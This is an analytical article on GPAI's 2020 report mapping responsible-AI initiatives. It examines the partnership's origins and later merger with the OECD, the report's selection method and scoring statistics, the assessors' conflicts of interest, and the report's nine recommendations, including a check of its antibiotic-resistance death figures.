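# GPAI's 2020 report "Areas for Future Action in the Responsible AI Ecosystem"

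## GPAI and how the report came to be written

*Areas for Future Action in the Responsible AI Ecosystem* surveys efforts around the world to make artificial intelligence "responsible", meaning human-centred, respectful of rights and useful to the public. The Future Society, a non-profit policy organisation, wrote it under contract in October and November 2020. It catalogued 214 initiatives, examined 30 of them closely and made nine recommendations for what the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, should do next. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that has housed GPAI's secretariat from the start, republished the text online on 18 May 2025. The web page for The Future Society's *Areas for future action in the responsible AI ecosystem* (2025) therefore looks much newer than the text, which was written two years before ChatGPT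 was released.

### From panel to partnership

GPAI began as a Canadian and French idea. On 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies, the two governments issued the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). They called for an "international study group" of government experts and outside specialists from science, industry and civil society, who would work independently and become a global point of reference on AI. In December Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced its name, the International Panel on AI. Under the mandate his office published, the panel would write assessments at its members' request, follow what the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations were already doing, and look for gaps.

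The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose scientists periodically assess climate research for governments. Four of the other five G7 countries liked or at least accepted the idea. The United States did not, and Simonite (2020) reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that it was still opposed more than a year later. Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed". She also thought it would duplicate the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that Washington had endorsed. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, answered that democracies needed common rules if they did not want AI used for Chinese-style surveillance.

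Concern about China persuaded the United States to join GPAI in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies had to counter China's record of "twisting technology". In the same interview, carried by Manufacturing Business Technology as *US Joins International AI Panel*, he said the United States had also joined because, after a year of negotiation, the partnership would "not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", a concession that shaped GPAI's later work.

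GPAI had changed its name before the report was written. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) attributes the change to US membership, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. The dates fit this explanation only loosely, since WIRED was already using the new name in January 2020, before the United States had joined. If American objections were the reason, the other governments must have given way on the name well before the United States became a member.

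GPAI officially launched on 15 June 2020. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) instead treated an online meeting of G7 technology ministers on 28 May as the formal launch. The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had joined by December 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). China has never been a member.

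### What GPAI was supposed to add

At the top, the new body had a council with government ministers among its members, a steering committee, and a plenary of the experts. Below them, four expert working groups dealt with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD ran the secretariat, and two national centres supported the experts. A new institution in Montréal, known by its French initials as CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, housed the centre that supported the other two. Science|Business reported at the launch that Canada had promised up to C$15 million over five years, while the other members had yet to reveal what they would pay.

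Other organisations were already developing norms for AI. In May 2019 the OECD countries had adopted the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under the five principles, AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect human rights and democratic values, including fairness; be transparent and explainable; and be robust, secure and safe; and the organisations and people who build and operate it should be accountable for how it works. The principles are accompanied by five recommendations to governments, on subjects such as research investment and skills. None of this is legally binding, but the leaders of the G20, including those of China and Russia, endorsed a version in June 2019.

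UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was meanwhile drafting a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 of its member states adopted in November 2021. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, had set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The European Commission was preparing the legislation that became the EU's AI Act. GPAI would have duplicated this work by drafting principles, a treaty or a statute, and the American condition ruled out all three anyway.

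The founders wanted GPAI to run applied projects, share analysis across disciplines and countries, and help governments avoid duplicating each other's work. Member states were free to ignore the results, and GPAI had no means of regulating companies.

GPAI's mission also referred to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that the UN's member states adopted in 2015 with a deadline of 2030. They cover poverty, hunger, health, education, climate and the strength of public institutions, among other things. The Future Society relied on both the SDGs and the OECD principles when it judged initiatives. The principles describe how people should build and run any AI system, while the SDGs list purposes it might be worth using AI for. An image classifier for crop disease could serve the second goal, on hunger, and still fail the principle on transparency.

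### Merger, and the rise of other forums

GPAI had 29 members by 2024, the year it stopped being a separate body. At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July, GPAI and the OECD announced an "integrated partnership" that would keep the GPAI name. Under a concept note annexed to the summit's declaration (OECD, 2024), all members would have equal standing whether or not they belonged to the OECD, and the OECD's rules of procedure would govern the budget and programme of work. Every OECD country was included, bringing the total to 44 countries.

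Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, bringing its membership to 46 countries plus the European Union. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, GPAI now has a ministerial council, a plenary that meets twice a year, a smaller steering group, more than 500 experts and a third centre, in Tokyo. Countries that want to join must adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation and pay €20,000 a year. The council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. GPAI (2026) listed current projects including a policy toolkit for governments, better data on computing capacity, and analysis of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

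Governments have conducted much of their diplomacy about the most advanced AI outside GPAI. In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop such systems. The OECD now manages a framework under which companies report on how they follow the code. The G7's leaders seem to have lost interest since. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found the subject mostly absent from that year's summit in Canada. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the leaders' texts the following month did not mention the process.

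A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes the series as the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance. The Bletchley meeting led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI and its risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning researcher who in 2020 co-chaired the GPAI working group behind The Future Society's report.

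Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members presented their first report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues recount that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. The panel is much closer than GPAI ever was to the IPCC for AI that Canada and France had in mind in 2018. However, experts convened in July 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) and an Oxford institute doubted that any single institution could lead. They pointed out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in rivalry between states.

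### How observers have judged GPAI

The most detailed assessment, which Brookings wrote just after the merger, is mostly about what went wrong. The two centres organised all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control and felt little ownership themselves. Money was also a problem, because governments find it nearly impossible to pay another government's research centre and because the founders, to attract members, had indicated that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Staff turnover was high. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

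On this account, confusion about GPAI's mission did more damage. Experts joined expecting to make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking. But several governments, including the United States, had insisted from the outset that GPAI would only supply practical tools for carrying out policies made elsewhere. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that anyone used. Meanwhile, the OECD's own network of experts developed a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, and worked on tracking incidents.

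Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) are harsher and much briefer in *Global AI governance*, a survey of the whole field. They write that GPAI's members had made "little progress" towards agreeing on "meaningful governance initiatives", even though the membership was narrower than the UN's. They also take China's absence as one sign that two separate systems of AI governance are forming. The first criticism is true, but it holds GPAI to a standard that its founders had dropped to get the United States to join. It would be fairer to judge GPAI by whether its practical projects helped anyone, and Roberts and colleagues do not examine those projects.

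On the other side, an essay from CIRSD, a think tank on international relations, describes GPAI as perhaps the AI organisation with the strongest state backing. Brookings considers the near doubling of the membership, from 15 to 29, GPAI's most demonstrable success, and an impressive one at a bad time for multilateral diplomacy. GPAI's own ministers praised its accomplishments in February 2026, but such praise is routine at ministerial meetings. The two independent assessments praise GPAI's membership, but neither identifies a policy that changed because of GPAI.

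### Eight weeks in the autumn of 2020

The working group on responsible AI first met, by video, on 31 July 2020. Bengio chaired it with Raja Chatila, who directed a laboratory on human-machine interaction at Sorbonne University. Its 30 members had been designated by GPAI's founding members or recommended by UNESCO, and were free to speak for themselves. They included Jack Clark, then at OpenAI; Virginia Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden; Francesca Rossi of IBM Research; and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. Seven observers also took part, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and officials from the OECD and UNESCO. Nearly two-thirds of the members were academics. The members lived in 17 countries, none in Africa, and the co-chairs admitted that the group needed more people from the Global South.

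The group's own account, GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI* (2020), records that on 25 August the members chose their first project, a review of national and international initiatives. They wanted to find gaps they could fill without repeating other people's work, and to have the results in time for GPAI's first summit in December. The volunteers could not do this themselves in three months, so they published a call for proposals in September. Nine of them formed a steering committee to choose a contractor and supervise the work. (The Future Society's acknowledgments list only eight committee members, including Rossi.) Nine proposals arrived by the deadline of 20 September, and the committee chose The Future Society on 28 September after two rounds of evaluation.

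Niki Iliadis managed the project and Nicolas Miailhe directed the research. Nicolas Moës, Sacha Alanoca and Delfina Belli were the analysts, and Caroline Galvan, Suzanne Bays and Sarah Cairns-Smith advised them. The team started on 2 October and showed the working group a draft on 27 October. In early November they ran three sessions in different time zones so that members everywhere could question the findings. The group saw a nearly final version on 16 November, and The Future Society delivered the report to CEIMIA on 23 November, eight weeks after winning the contract.

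In their foreword, Bengio and Chatila wrote that The Future Society "acted independently from the working group" but consulted its members and steering committee. The Future Society counted three meetings with the full group, four with the steering committee, three feedback sessions, seven interviews, a questionnaire and more than 400 comments on shared documents. The steering committee met on 2 and 12 November to debate which recommendations could go into the final text.

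So The Future Society was independent in the way a consultant is, writing the report and taking responsibility for it, rather than in the way an outside evaluator is. The clearest example is the report's main organisational proposal, that the group should set up small committees on particular problems. The co-chairs had raised this idea on 5 October, three days after The Future Society began work. On 8 November, two weeks before the report was delivered, they drew on the preliminary recommendations and asked members to volunteer for five such committees. It is hard to tell from the record who persuaded whom, and both sides probably had the idea early. Either way, the proposal cannot count as an outsider's independent finding about what GPAI needed.

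The same closeness affected the evidence. The 30 initiatives The Future Society selected for closer study included the OECD's AI recommendation, UNESCO's draft recommendation, a project called AI Commons and a review of online targeting by Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. All four organisations had someone in the working group, as a member or an observer. Several of these initiatives were obvious choices on any criteria, and nothing suggests that anyone lobbied for them. Still, some of the people commenting on the drafts came from organisations whose work The Future Society was assessing.

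The report's opinions were its authors' own, and neither GPAI nor the member governments were formally bound to accept them. Bengio and Chatila used this freedom in the working group's own report for the December summit. They picked out three of the four proposed areas for action as "especially pertinent", leaving out the one on measuring whether responsible-AI initiatives have any effect.

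## How the report catalogued 214 initiatives and selected 30

The Future Society wanted a picture of the whole field before it advised GPAI on where to work, so it defined an initiative broadly, as any deliberate attempt to create formal or informal mechanisms that affect people's behaviour. Laws, guidelines, task forces, software tools, regular conferences and whole organisations all counted. The definition came from the study of institutions, especially the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist known for her research on how communities govern shared resources.

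### Where the entries came from

The team started with three published inventories: one by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who listed ethics guidelines; one by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, who linked different sets of AI principles; and one by Fjeld and colleagues, who looked for consensus among such principles. It added the working group's background papers and its own earlier maps of the field. Then it searched for initiatives in countries that were still badly underrepresented, and asked the working group's members for anything it had missed. It used news coverage, official websites and existing literature to record ten attributes of each initiative, including its sector, country of origin, target audience and the date it became public.

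Every entry went into at least one of three categories. "AI and Ethics" (120 entries) held texts that describe the future their authors want, such as a Council of Europe charter on AI in the courts. "AI and Governance" (117) held ways of achieving it, such as audits, standards and certificates. "AI and Social Good" (52) held applied projects that explicitly served one of the SDGs. The counts add up to 289 rather than 214 because many initiatives belonged to more than one category. Ethics and governance shared 58 entries, so the line between stating a principle and saying how to apply it was often hard to draw.

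### What the counts showed

By 11 November 2020 the catalogue covered 38 countries and regions and 189 organisations or authors. The oldest entry dated from April 2011 and the newest from September 2020. The average start date was April 2018 for ethics initiatives, November 2018 for governance and February 2019 for social good. The Future Society interpreted this as a shift across the field "from principles to practice to applied projects".

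That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The averages are only ten months apart in a catalogue spanning more than nine years, and the report gives no measure of spread. How the team collected the entries could also explain part of the pattern. The three starting inventories all covered guidelines or principles and came out in 2019 and 2020, so they missed any that appeared later. Governance tools and applied projects probably reached the catalogue mostly through the team's own searches and members' suggestions, which continued into autumn 2020. Ethics entries would then look older even if people had kept writing principles at the same rate.

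More than 58% of the 214 entries came from Europe and North America, and only three (1.4%) came from Africa. Emerging and developing economies other than China supplied 19. Of those, 14 were social-good projects (74%, against 24% for the catalogue as a whole). Only five of the 179 entries on ethics or governance came from these countries. The authors thought this imbalance could hinder the adoption of responsible AI there.

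The team worked in Chinese, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Japanese and Spanish, and acknowledged significant gaps for African, Arabic, South-East Asian and Central and Eastern European initiatives. It thought its own background and that of the working group had probably influenced which regions were thinly covered. It had only a few days to update the catalogue before scoring began, and did not present the result as comprehensive. The numbers are so small that four more guidelines from developing countries would have lowered the 74% to 61%. The 1.4% for Africa is what one team found in a few weeks, with help from a group that had no members based there. Africa's true share may well be low too, but the catalogue is too incomplete to show how low.

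### From the catalogue to the shortlist

To choose a sample for closer study, the team adapted a World Bank guide for evaluating development aid. The team defined 23 indicators and grouped them under four criteria, each scored from 0 to 5.

| Criterion | Number of indicators | Examples | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives | 5 | Geographical scope; collaboration across sectors and regions | Both rounds |
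| Diversity and inclusiveness | 7 | Make-up of the core team; inclusion of marginalised groups | Both rounds |
| Effectiveness, and alignment with the SDGs and OECD AI Principles | 5 | Clarity of objectives; number of SDGs served | Second round |
| Maturity and potential for adoption | 6 | Stage of development; budget; scalability | Second round |

In the first round, the team scored every initiative on its potential to contribute to GPAI and on its diversity, for a total out of 10. The team dropped those that scored below 7, which left 64. It then researched the 64 more thoroughly, looking at who worked on them, what had gone well or badly, and which SDGs and OECD principles they addressed. It scored them on all four criteria, including the two from the first round, and kept the 35 that scored more than 15 out of 20.

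In the final selection step, the team worked down the ranking to remove near-duplicates, dropping any initiative that was too similar to a higher-ranked one in country, sector, category or organisation. This removed five initiatives, which the report does not name. The test evidently left room for judgement, because two of the 30 remaining initiatives come from the standards arm of the IEEE, an engineers' association, and both are worldwide efforts on the ethics of autonomous systems. The team then sent a questionnaire about good practices, staffing and difficulties to the people behind the 30 initiatives, and received answers from 25.

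The shortlist looks quite different from the catalogue. Eleven of the 30 span several regions, and only seven belong to Europe or North America alone. The report lists two entries under Africa, but Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong company, runs one of them. Twelve of the shortlisted initiatives are wholly or partly social-good projects. The selection criteria explain much of the difference, since country of origin and category both counted as indicators of diversity. The 30 are also an odd collection to rank on a single scale, as they include UNESCO's draft recommendation, a free online course with more than 545,000 sign-ups, a Mexican system for assessing the condition of ecosystems, and a pilot to screen diabetics for eye disease in three Mexican hospitals.

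### The entry for Open Kinyarwanda

In an appendix, The Future Society gave each shortlisted initiative an entry of a page or two, with a field for each criterion. One of the more appealing examples is Open Kinyarwanda. Developers of speech software need many hours of recordings matched to text. More than 12 million people in Rwanda speak Kinyarwanda, but the organisers found no freely available texts to start from. Digital Umuganda, named after *umuganda*, a Rwandan custom of voluntary work on physical infrastructure, set out to build a public dataset with the German development agency GIZ, the Mozilla Foundation and Rwandan government institutions. It asked volunteers to donate sentences and recordings. When the pandemic stopped its collection events, existing contributors recruited new ones online. The project gathered more than 1,200 hours of speech in 11 months.

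Under diversity, the authors noted that most of the core team were Rwandan and that the volunteers came from local universities and the general public. Under effectiveness, they cited the 1,200 hours and listed three SDGs, on innovation, inequality and cities. Under maturity, they cited the network of volunteers and the advice the project was giving to a similar effort in Luganda, a Ugandan language.

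The dataset was meant to help people who cannot read, or who have disabilities, get information and services by voice. It is easy to see why the project did well, but the report mentioned no voice product and no users. It also named no OECD principle that the project met, although the effectiveness criterion covers those principles.

The appendix is more explicit about results still to come for New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments by government agencies about how they use algorithms. Success meant that agencies signed the charter and rated the risks of their algorithms in the short term, kept their commitments in the medium term, and gained more public trust in the long term. New Zealand had published the charter only in July 2020, so the authors could report 26 signatories and a review planned for the following year. They acknowledged that the charter was not explicitly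 intended to serve the SDGs.

### How far to trust the scores

The entries contain few results because of the choice of indicators. Fifteen of the 23 indicators measure inputs, such as staff and budget, or activities, such as consulting the public. Six measure outputs, the immediate products of the work. The other two are meant to measure outcomes, the changes that the work brings about, but strictly speaking neither does, because one records the initiative's category and the other estimates its potential to benefit marginalised groups or countries in the Global South.

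The report explained that most of the initiatives were still under way and had no outcomes yet, and that outcomes are notoriously hard to attribute to a project, even in development aid, where evaluators have long practice. This is a fair excuse for not assessing the outcomes of a charter that was a few months old. It is less convincing for the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched in January 2017. More than 5,000 people had signed them by 2020, and the team could have asked whether any of the signatories had changed how they worked.

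The order of the rounds probably did more to shape the shortlist, because the team considered effectiveness only after discarding about 70% of the entries. A project that had demonstrably helped thousands of people but involved only one country, one discipline and one sector could fail the first round. That is defensible if the aim is to find partners for an international body, which was roughly what GPAI wanted. But the 30 are the initiatives that suited GPAI, and the team may have rejected better ones.

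The report cites a correlation of 0.36 between the first-round and second-round scores as grounds for confidence in the first round. (The measure is Pearson's *r*, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.) This is weak evidence, because a correlation of 0.36 means that the two sets of scores share only about 13% of their variance. The estimate is also imprecise. Only 64 initiatives had both scores, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.56.

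Some correlation was also likely from the start, because half of the available points in the second round came from criteria that the team had already scored. Suppose that it had copied those scores over unchanged, and that its new scores for effectiveness and maturity were unrelated to them. The second-round totals would still correlate with the first-round scores:

- at 0.71, if the old and new halves had the same standard deviation;
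- at 0.36, if the new half had a standard deviation about 2.6 times as large.

The team could have got its 0.36 even if the first round was useless as a guide to effectiveness or maturity, because every surviving initiative had a first-round score between 7 and 10, while the new scores could fall anywhere from 0 to 10.

The first round may still have been sound. Leaving out low scorers tends to lower a correlation, so the figure for the full catalogue might have been higher. But the team never scored the rejected initiatives on effectiveness or maturity, so it could not know how many good ones it had rejected. It could have estimated this by scoring a random 20 of them in the second round, though that may have been a lot of extra work for an eight-week contract.

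The report also gives the number of initiatives considered as 214, but a footnote puts it at 207, the number in the catalogue on 22 October. The seven added later apparently could not be selected. The discrepancy makes little difference, as 64 is 30% of 214 and 31% of 207.

The report does not print the individual scores or explain in the text how the indicators added up to a mark out of 5. Readers therefore cannot tell which initiatives only just passed, or how the list would change with a slightly different cutoff. The report makes a similar criticism of one of the initiatives it selected, a Beijing-based repository of AI projects for the SDGs, listing "lack of transparency over rating scheme" among the repository's weaknesses.

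### Assessors and assessed

Publishing the scores would have been most useful for the initiatives in which the assessors had an interest. One of these was Project AIMS (Artificial Intelligence against Modern Slavery), which was developing software to analyse the statements that companies must publish about slavery in their supply chains. The anti-slavery group Walk Free announced in a press release, *Artificial intelligence to assist in the fight against modern slavery* (15 June 2020), that it was funding the project with The Future Society as its partner. The release quoted The Future Society's president, Nicolas Miailhe, who was directing the research for GPAI less than four months later.

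The appendix openly lists The Future Society among the organisations behind AIMS. But its staff credited their own organisation's project with "strong partnerships", "deep domain knowledge" and high potential for expansion. The software was still a prototype with a baseline accuracy of 68%, so the 90% accuracy rate given in the appendix must be a target. AIMS was also very new. The appendix dates its launch to June 2020, while Walk Free's *Digital insights into modern slavery* (2021) dates it to May 2020. A project that new seems unlikely to have scored high on maturity, though it could have passed with a single point there and full marks on everything else. According to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), AIMS was featured at GPAI's December 2020 summit as a promising use of responsible AI.

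The Future Society also had a hand in the Global Governance of AI Roundtable, a yearly meeting in Dubai under the UAE's minister for AI, and here the appendix is less forthcoming. It names the World Government Summit as the organisation responsible and mentions The Future Society only by its initials, in a list of institutes involved. Yet in The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), a press release about the first meeting, it had described itself as "honored to help convene" the event and said that it had contributed to the organisation. The appendix describes the four people who co-produced the roundtable by gender, nationality and professional background, but not by employer. A reader would not learn from it that the assessor had helped to run the event. (The topics discussed at the roundtable included the design of GPAI itself.)

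Members of the working group had ties to initiatives under review, as shown by the affiliations in GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). Francesca Rossi of IBM sat on the steering committee, which guided the method. IBM's AI Explainability 360, software that helps people understand how a model reaches its results, made the shortlist, and *Areas for Future Action* classes it as the only private-sector entry. Catherine Régis, also on the committee, worked at the Université de Montréal, which produced the shortlisted Montréal Declaration on responsible AI. Members from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and AI Commons belonged only to the wider group. The committee commented while the selection was under way, so its members may have known which initiatives were still being considered.

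Miailhe may also have been connected to the IEEE's ethics initiative, another on the shortlist. A speaker's biography, OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe*, lists him on three of the initiative's committees, but the biography is later than the report, so he could have joined in between.

The Future Society included no rule in the report for when an assessor should step aside, and no statement on conflicts of interest. GPAI mentioned no such rule either when it described how the committee supervised the work.

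Some overlap was hard to avoid because responsible AI was a small field and GPAI had recruited people who already worked in it. If the team had barred all their organisations, it would have had to leave out even the OECD principles and UNESCO's recommendation. The same people and institutions kept sharing projects afterwards. Mila, the institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, now has a page titled *AI against Modern Slavery (AIMS)*, which credits The Future Society and Walk Free with the project's first phase.

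This defence is much stronger for the OECD principles than for a prototype a few months old. The Future Society could have asked an outsider to score AIMS and the Dubai roundtable, or described them separately without ranking them. Either would have taken very little time. AIMS may have earned its place, but readers have to rely on the judgment of one of its partners.

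## The four areas for action and the nine recommendations

The Future Society drew four "areas for future action" and nine recommendations from its study of the 30 shortlisted initiatives. Most of the recommendations were for the working group that hired it.

| Area | Problem | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing global issues | Most initiatives are too broad and miss the most important problems | 1. Set up a regular process for choosing priorities. 2. Create focused committees |
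| Design for impact | Many initiatives have no clear way to achieve results or measure them | 3. Agree on common definitions and measurements. 4. Develop a method of impact assessment |
| A stronger ecosystem | Initiatives overlap, and governments need help to apply their results | 5. Create a committee on governance. 6. Help initiatives coordinate. 7. Build policymakers' skills |
| Diversity and inclusion | Initiatives struggle to hear from marginalised groups and the Global South | 8. Develop and spread good practices. 9. Collect wider views with bodies such as UNESCO |

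The full programme was a lot of work for 30 experts with other jobs. It involved five committees and up to four task forces, and the recommendations came with no budget.

### Committees for pressing issues

To choose its priorities, the working group would hold a regular round of discussion, perhaps once a year, with the SDGs as a guide. Members would weigh four factors:

- impact: whether the world badly needs a solution, for instance because the market has failed to supply one;
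- urgency: whether there is an opening for progress now, and whether delay would be costly;
- feasibility: whether AI can help safely and at a reasonable cost;
- relevance: whether an international body such as GPAI is well placed to act.

The Future Society accepted that AI was the wrong tool for some problems and that others did not need international action. It still proposed four committees straight away, rather than have the group wait for the new process. Each would advise GPAI's governments on the scientific consensus about its subject, including the main uncertainties.

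The social media committee had the most detailed remit. It would work out what kinds of profile-based targeting were acceptable in advertising and on social media. It would encourage research on AI tools for tasks such as detecting fake news. It would also encourage independent research on the software that platforms already used, including recommender systems, which choose the items a user sees, and press the companies to be more open about how all this worked.

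The education committee would design projects to support teachers, improve the assessment of learning and teach people about AI, and would study whether AI tools for education suited lower-income countries. The committee on drug discovery and open science would look for ways to direct AI towards the drugs that public health needs most, rather than the most profitable ones, and for licensing terms that poorer countries could afford. The climate and biodiversity committee would apply AI to problems such as renewable energy productivity and species loss, and try to reduce the environmental harm AI itself causes.

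### Trying the priority test on antibiotics

The Future Society called antibiotics a particularly urgent case for the drug discovery committee but did not show how antibiotics rated on the four factors.

On impact, The Future Society wrote that the market's failure to develop antibiotics was "expected to lead to over 10 million deaths per year by 2050". It cited two sources. In *No Time to Wait* (2019), a report by the UN coordination group on drug resistance (IACG), 10 million is a World Bank worst case that assumes nobody takes any action. The figure covers all deaths from drug resistance, which IACG blamed on the overuse of existing drugs and poor sanitation as well as the shortage of new drugs. *Changing Priorities in Vaccinology* (Tagliabue and Rappuoli, 2018) gave 10 million a year as an estimate for the period after 2050. The Future Society presented a worst case as an expectation,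 added "over", and attributed all the deaths to one cause.

Newer estimates are much lower. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough forecast. It counts a death as attributable to resistance if the patient would have survived the same infection had the drugs worked, and as associated with resistance if the patient had a resistant infection and would have survived without any infection. It forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050, up from 1.14 million in 2021, and 8.22 million associated deaths. Even the top of its range for associated deaths, 9.65 million, is below 10 million. The forecast covers only bacteria, while IACG's definition of resistance also includes viruses, fungi and parasites, but bacteria are the right comparison for a claim about antibiotics.

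In November 2026 the World Health Organization was using a figure of 39 million deaths between then and 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). That averages about 1.6 million a year. The modelled figures may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, where resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than expected from modelling. But doubling the forecast of attributable deaths for the whole world would still give fewer than 4 million in 2050. Antibiotics easily meet the impact criterion even with the lower numbers, so the exaggeration was unnecessary.

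The case for urgency was good in 2020 and is stronger now. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* summarises WHO surveillance data showing that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations tracked, although nearly half of all countries sent no data for 2023. There is also a political opening, because governments at the UN agreed in 2024 to reduce deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030 (*Inclusion of antimicrobial resistance in a pandemic agreement*).

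Feasibility is harder to judge from what The Future Society offered. It pointed the committee to Insilico Medicine's drug discovery project in Africa, but the entry on that project does not mention any antibiotic. The entry's main evidence of effectiveness is the company's own suggestion that its technology could halve the cost of medical treatment within a couple of years. Cheaper discovery would also solve only part of the problem if companies still could not make money from the finished drug.

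Better care and wider access to antibiotics may save more lives than new drugs. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care and access would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes several dangerous resistant species, would prevent 11.1 million. The comparison is not quite fair, since the larger figure apparently includes deaths from infections that existing drugs can treat, but the gap is very wide.

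WHO and the UN's food and agriculture agency were already working together on antimicrobial resistance, and IACG had asked for a new leadership group and a scientific panel. GPAI could have made a narrower contribution on the terms under which laboratories share data and license drugs they find with AI. Antibiotics were therefore a reasonable choice for the committee, but more because its remit covered licensing and access than because of what AI could discover.

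The example also raises a doubt about using the SDGs to choose priorities because, as IACG pointed out, the goals did not mention drug resistance. The UN later added an indicator for resistant bloodstream infections.

### Measuring what AI does

The second area responds to the criticism that many initiatives lacked a convincing "impact pathway", an account of the steps leading from their work to results. The Future Society wanted GPAI's governments to reach an international agreement on what responsible AI is and how to measure it at three levels.

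- **The system, before anyone uses it.** Examples include its fairness, explainability and energy use, the size and variety of its training data, and how far it behaves as expected.
- **The application in use.** Here the metrics include how much humans intervene, how many people its decisions affect, and what a failure would cost.
- **Its ultimate effects.** These include the 231 indicators that the UN uses to track the SDGs.

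The shortlisted project to screen Mexican diabetics for eye disease illustrates why the levels need separate measurements. Its developers aimed to detect at least 80% of patients with the disease and to clear 95% of those without it. Their models had achieved 80–89% and 85–92%, respectively. These figures measure the system. How often doctors overrule it would measure its use, and whether it achieves the project's goal of reducing blindness would measure its effects. A very accurate model could still fail to prevent any blindness, for example if patients could not get treatment after the diagnosis.

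The effects are the hardest to measure. The SDG indicators would not help much, because most of them describe whole countries, and a screening programme in three hospitals would hardly show up in Mexico's national statistics.

The Future Society also recommended a common impact assessment method to check whether a system was compatible with a society's values and whether its use advanced the SDGs. The working group would start with a general version, building on a framework from the AI Now Institute, and the committees would adapt it to their own subjects.

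### Governance, coordination and inclusion

The fifth committee would deal with governance across all subjects. It would review and refine tools such as audits, risk assessments and tax incentives, and promote the best of them to governments. The Future Society wanted it to make sure people could trace any harm to the developer, operator or criminal responsible. The duty to be transparent would grow with a system's economic impact. Where AI helps people make high-stakes decisions, The Future Society wanted evaluators to judge the quality of the final decision as well as the software's accuracy. This is sensible because an accurate tool can still lead to bad decisions if people misunderstand its output or trust it too much.

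"Areas for Future Action in the Responsible AI Ecosystem" argues that some overlap between initiatives was healthy, because competition could improve them, but that it confused outsiders such as regulators and trade unions. It calls for GPAI to connect the people who wrote principles with those who built governance tools and those who ran applied projects. GPAI would also help officials learn to choose and use such tools and to take part in setting international standards.

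On inclusion, the report recommends that GPAI first find out who is missing from the debate, then make material easier to use and available in more languages. GPAI would work with the OECD, WHO and UNESCO to invite marginalised groups and underrepresented regions to contribute. One model for this outreach was UNESCO's consultation on its draft recommendation, which drew about 50,000 comments.

### Where the recommendations came from

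The mapping supports some of these recommendations better than others. The catalogue clearly showed a lack of diversity, even allowing for the team's own blind spots. The entries for shortlisted initiatives also support the complaint about measurement. More than 350 organisations and other stakeholders had tested the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI, but the effect of the revised version was unclear. The Council of Europe had specified no way to monitor whether courts followed its charter on AI. Even when initiatives were too new to have results, their organisers could have said what they would measure.

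The mapping had much less influence on the choice of committees. The co-chairs had raised the idea of committees before the team finished the catalogue that it scored. The Future Society attributed the four subjects to the working group and said they had been "considered relevant" under the four factors, but it did not publish an assessment of the subjects against those factors. Its entry for Insilico Medicine already described drug discovery as one of the group's priorities, and it then recommended Insilico's project as a starting point for the drug discovery committee. In this case at least, the priority seems to have preceded the supporting example.

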